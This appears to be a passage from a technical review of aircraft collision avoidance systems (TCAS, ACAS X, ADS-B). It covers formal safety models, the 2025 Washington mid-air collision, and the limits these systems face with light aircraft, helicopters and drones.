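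Reversing the ownship's advisory to a climb would have been easier. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that monitoring of the previous version in Europe revealed two safety problems, one of them in how the system decided when to reverse. Version 7.1 reverses in more of the cases where two aircraft chase each other vertically.

The other problem was that some pilots increased their vertical speed in response to "adjust vertical speed, adjust", an advisory that always called for reducing it. Version 7.1 replaced the advisory with "level off, level off". In UK and French recordings from 2009, covering 3.4 million flight hours, analysts found two events linked to each problem. Events this rare might never appear in a simulation unless its developers model pilots who make mistakes.

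ACAS X should cope better than TCAS when an intruder's pilot ignores an advisory. In European simulations, its safety advantage was 16 to 24% when pilots complied, but about 47% when one of them did not.

### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter. Katz and colleagues write that it was the world's first mid-air collision involving a jet transport in nine years, and that TCAS worked as intended. TCAS does not issue resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet because they could send aircraft into the ground or disrupt landings. The two aircraft collided at about 300 feet, so the jet's crew received only a traffic alert, which warns of nearby aircraft but recommends no manoeuvre.

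The seven models of Cleaveland and colleagues have no such limit. They describe the aircraft only by their relative positions and speeds, so they contain no ground, and an advisory to descend can be safe in the model at any altitude. Near a runway, an advisory system can realistically only tell the pilot to climb or stop descending, so a winning strategy that depends on reversing to a descent is no use there.

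The rules also allowed the aircraft to come very close. According to Aviation International News' *Task Group* (2026), which reports on a National Academies committee's review of the airspace, a helicopter at the highest permitted altitude on its route would pass no more than 75 feet below an aircraft landing on one of the runways. If the two are also within 500 feet horizontally, that is an NMAC, even if both pilots fly exactly as authorised. Crews accept altimeter errors of up to 75 feet in ground checks, and an error that large could eliminate the gap.

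Wesley Olson of MIT Lincoln Laboratory said that all three layers of protection had gaps that night: route design, separation by controllers and pilots, and collision avoidance. Some gaps outside the cockpit remained almost two years later. During four days in November 2026, the airport's controllers assigned no altitudes to helicopters.

Changing the cap on the intruder's acceleration would have made little difference here. Every proof about ACAS X assumes that the encounter starts inside a safe region, and two aircraft 75 feet apart vertically may already be outside it by the time they are close enough to risk a collision. Katz and colleagues conclude from the accident that ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, is needed.

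### Aircraft that broadcast their position

Many aircraft now carry ADS-B Out, which regularly broadcasts their position (usually from satellite navigation), speed and vertical rate. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts. After the Washington collision, US lawmakers agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on all aircraft that carry ADS-B Out (Noëth, *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision*, 2026).

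Better data would help the ownship detect a manoeuvre sooner. According to Lee and colleagues, TCAS and ACAS X receive the intruder's altitude in steps of 25 feet and must estimate its vertical speed from these. An intruder that accelerates upwards at g/4 can take up to 2.5 seconds to move 25 feet, and by then it is climbing at 1,200 ft/min. A vertical rate broadcast over ADS-B can reveal the climb earlier, but collision avoidance systems must first check ADS-B data against the intruder's transponder.

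An ownship that knew the intruder's acceleration at every moment could match it exactly, and would not have to keep accelerating away from an intruder that was flying level. It would still need enough reserve to reach *a*_lo + *c* in case the intruder then accelerated at *c*, so the inequality in Model 2 would stay the same and the ownship could not escape a wider range of intruders.

An intruder's pilot who sees the ownship on a display may turn or climb before either aircraft receives an advisory. This usually helps, but if both pilots act on their displays, they can choose the same direction. An uncorrelated encounter model cannot represent these reactions because it samples the two paths independently, whereas an adversarial model already includes intruders that react. Limits on the intruder's motion do not protect against false position data from a faulty sensor or deliberate spoofing.

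### Light aircraft, helicopters and drones

Many aircraft will not cooperate because they have no collision avoidance system. The European Union (2025) requires one only on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers, and exempts uncrewed aircraft. Katz and colleagues estimate that US general aviation, which includes most light aircraft, has one mid-air collision every 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for jet transports.

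Airliners can usually outclimb light aircraft, many of which can sustain a climb of only about 700 ft/min. A light aircraft's horizontal path is harder to predict because it can turn quickly. At 100 knots and 30 degrees of bank, it turns at more than 6° per second, over twice the rate of an airliner at 250 knots and the same bank angle. A low *v*_max and a modest cap on climb rate would suit a light aircraft, but the turn limits in some neural network proofs are too low for it.

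Helicopters and small drones can also hover, so they can stay near the ownship for much longer than an aeroplane, which has to keep moving. Model 3's lower limit of zero on the closure rate is therefore realistic for them, but its ban on reversing the closure rate is not. An airliner at 250 knots takes 72 seconds to turn round at 2.5° per second. A quadcopter tilted by 30° accelerates sideways at more than half a g, so it can go from 40 knots in one direction to 40 knots in the other in about seven seconds.

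When the ownship is a drone, its performance limits change too. The ACAS X versions for drones use lower target climb rates, and developers have proposed a smaller NMAC volume for small drones. A smaller volume takes less time to escape, which partly makes up for a slow climb. Recent studies of advisories that change speed found little benefit in the final seconds before a collision, although a drone that can stop in mid-air may use speed changes to avoid a conflict earlier.
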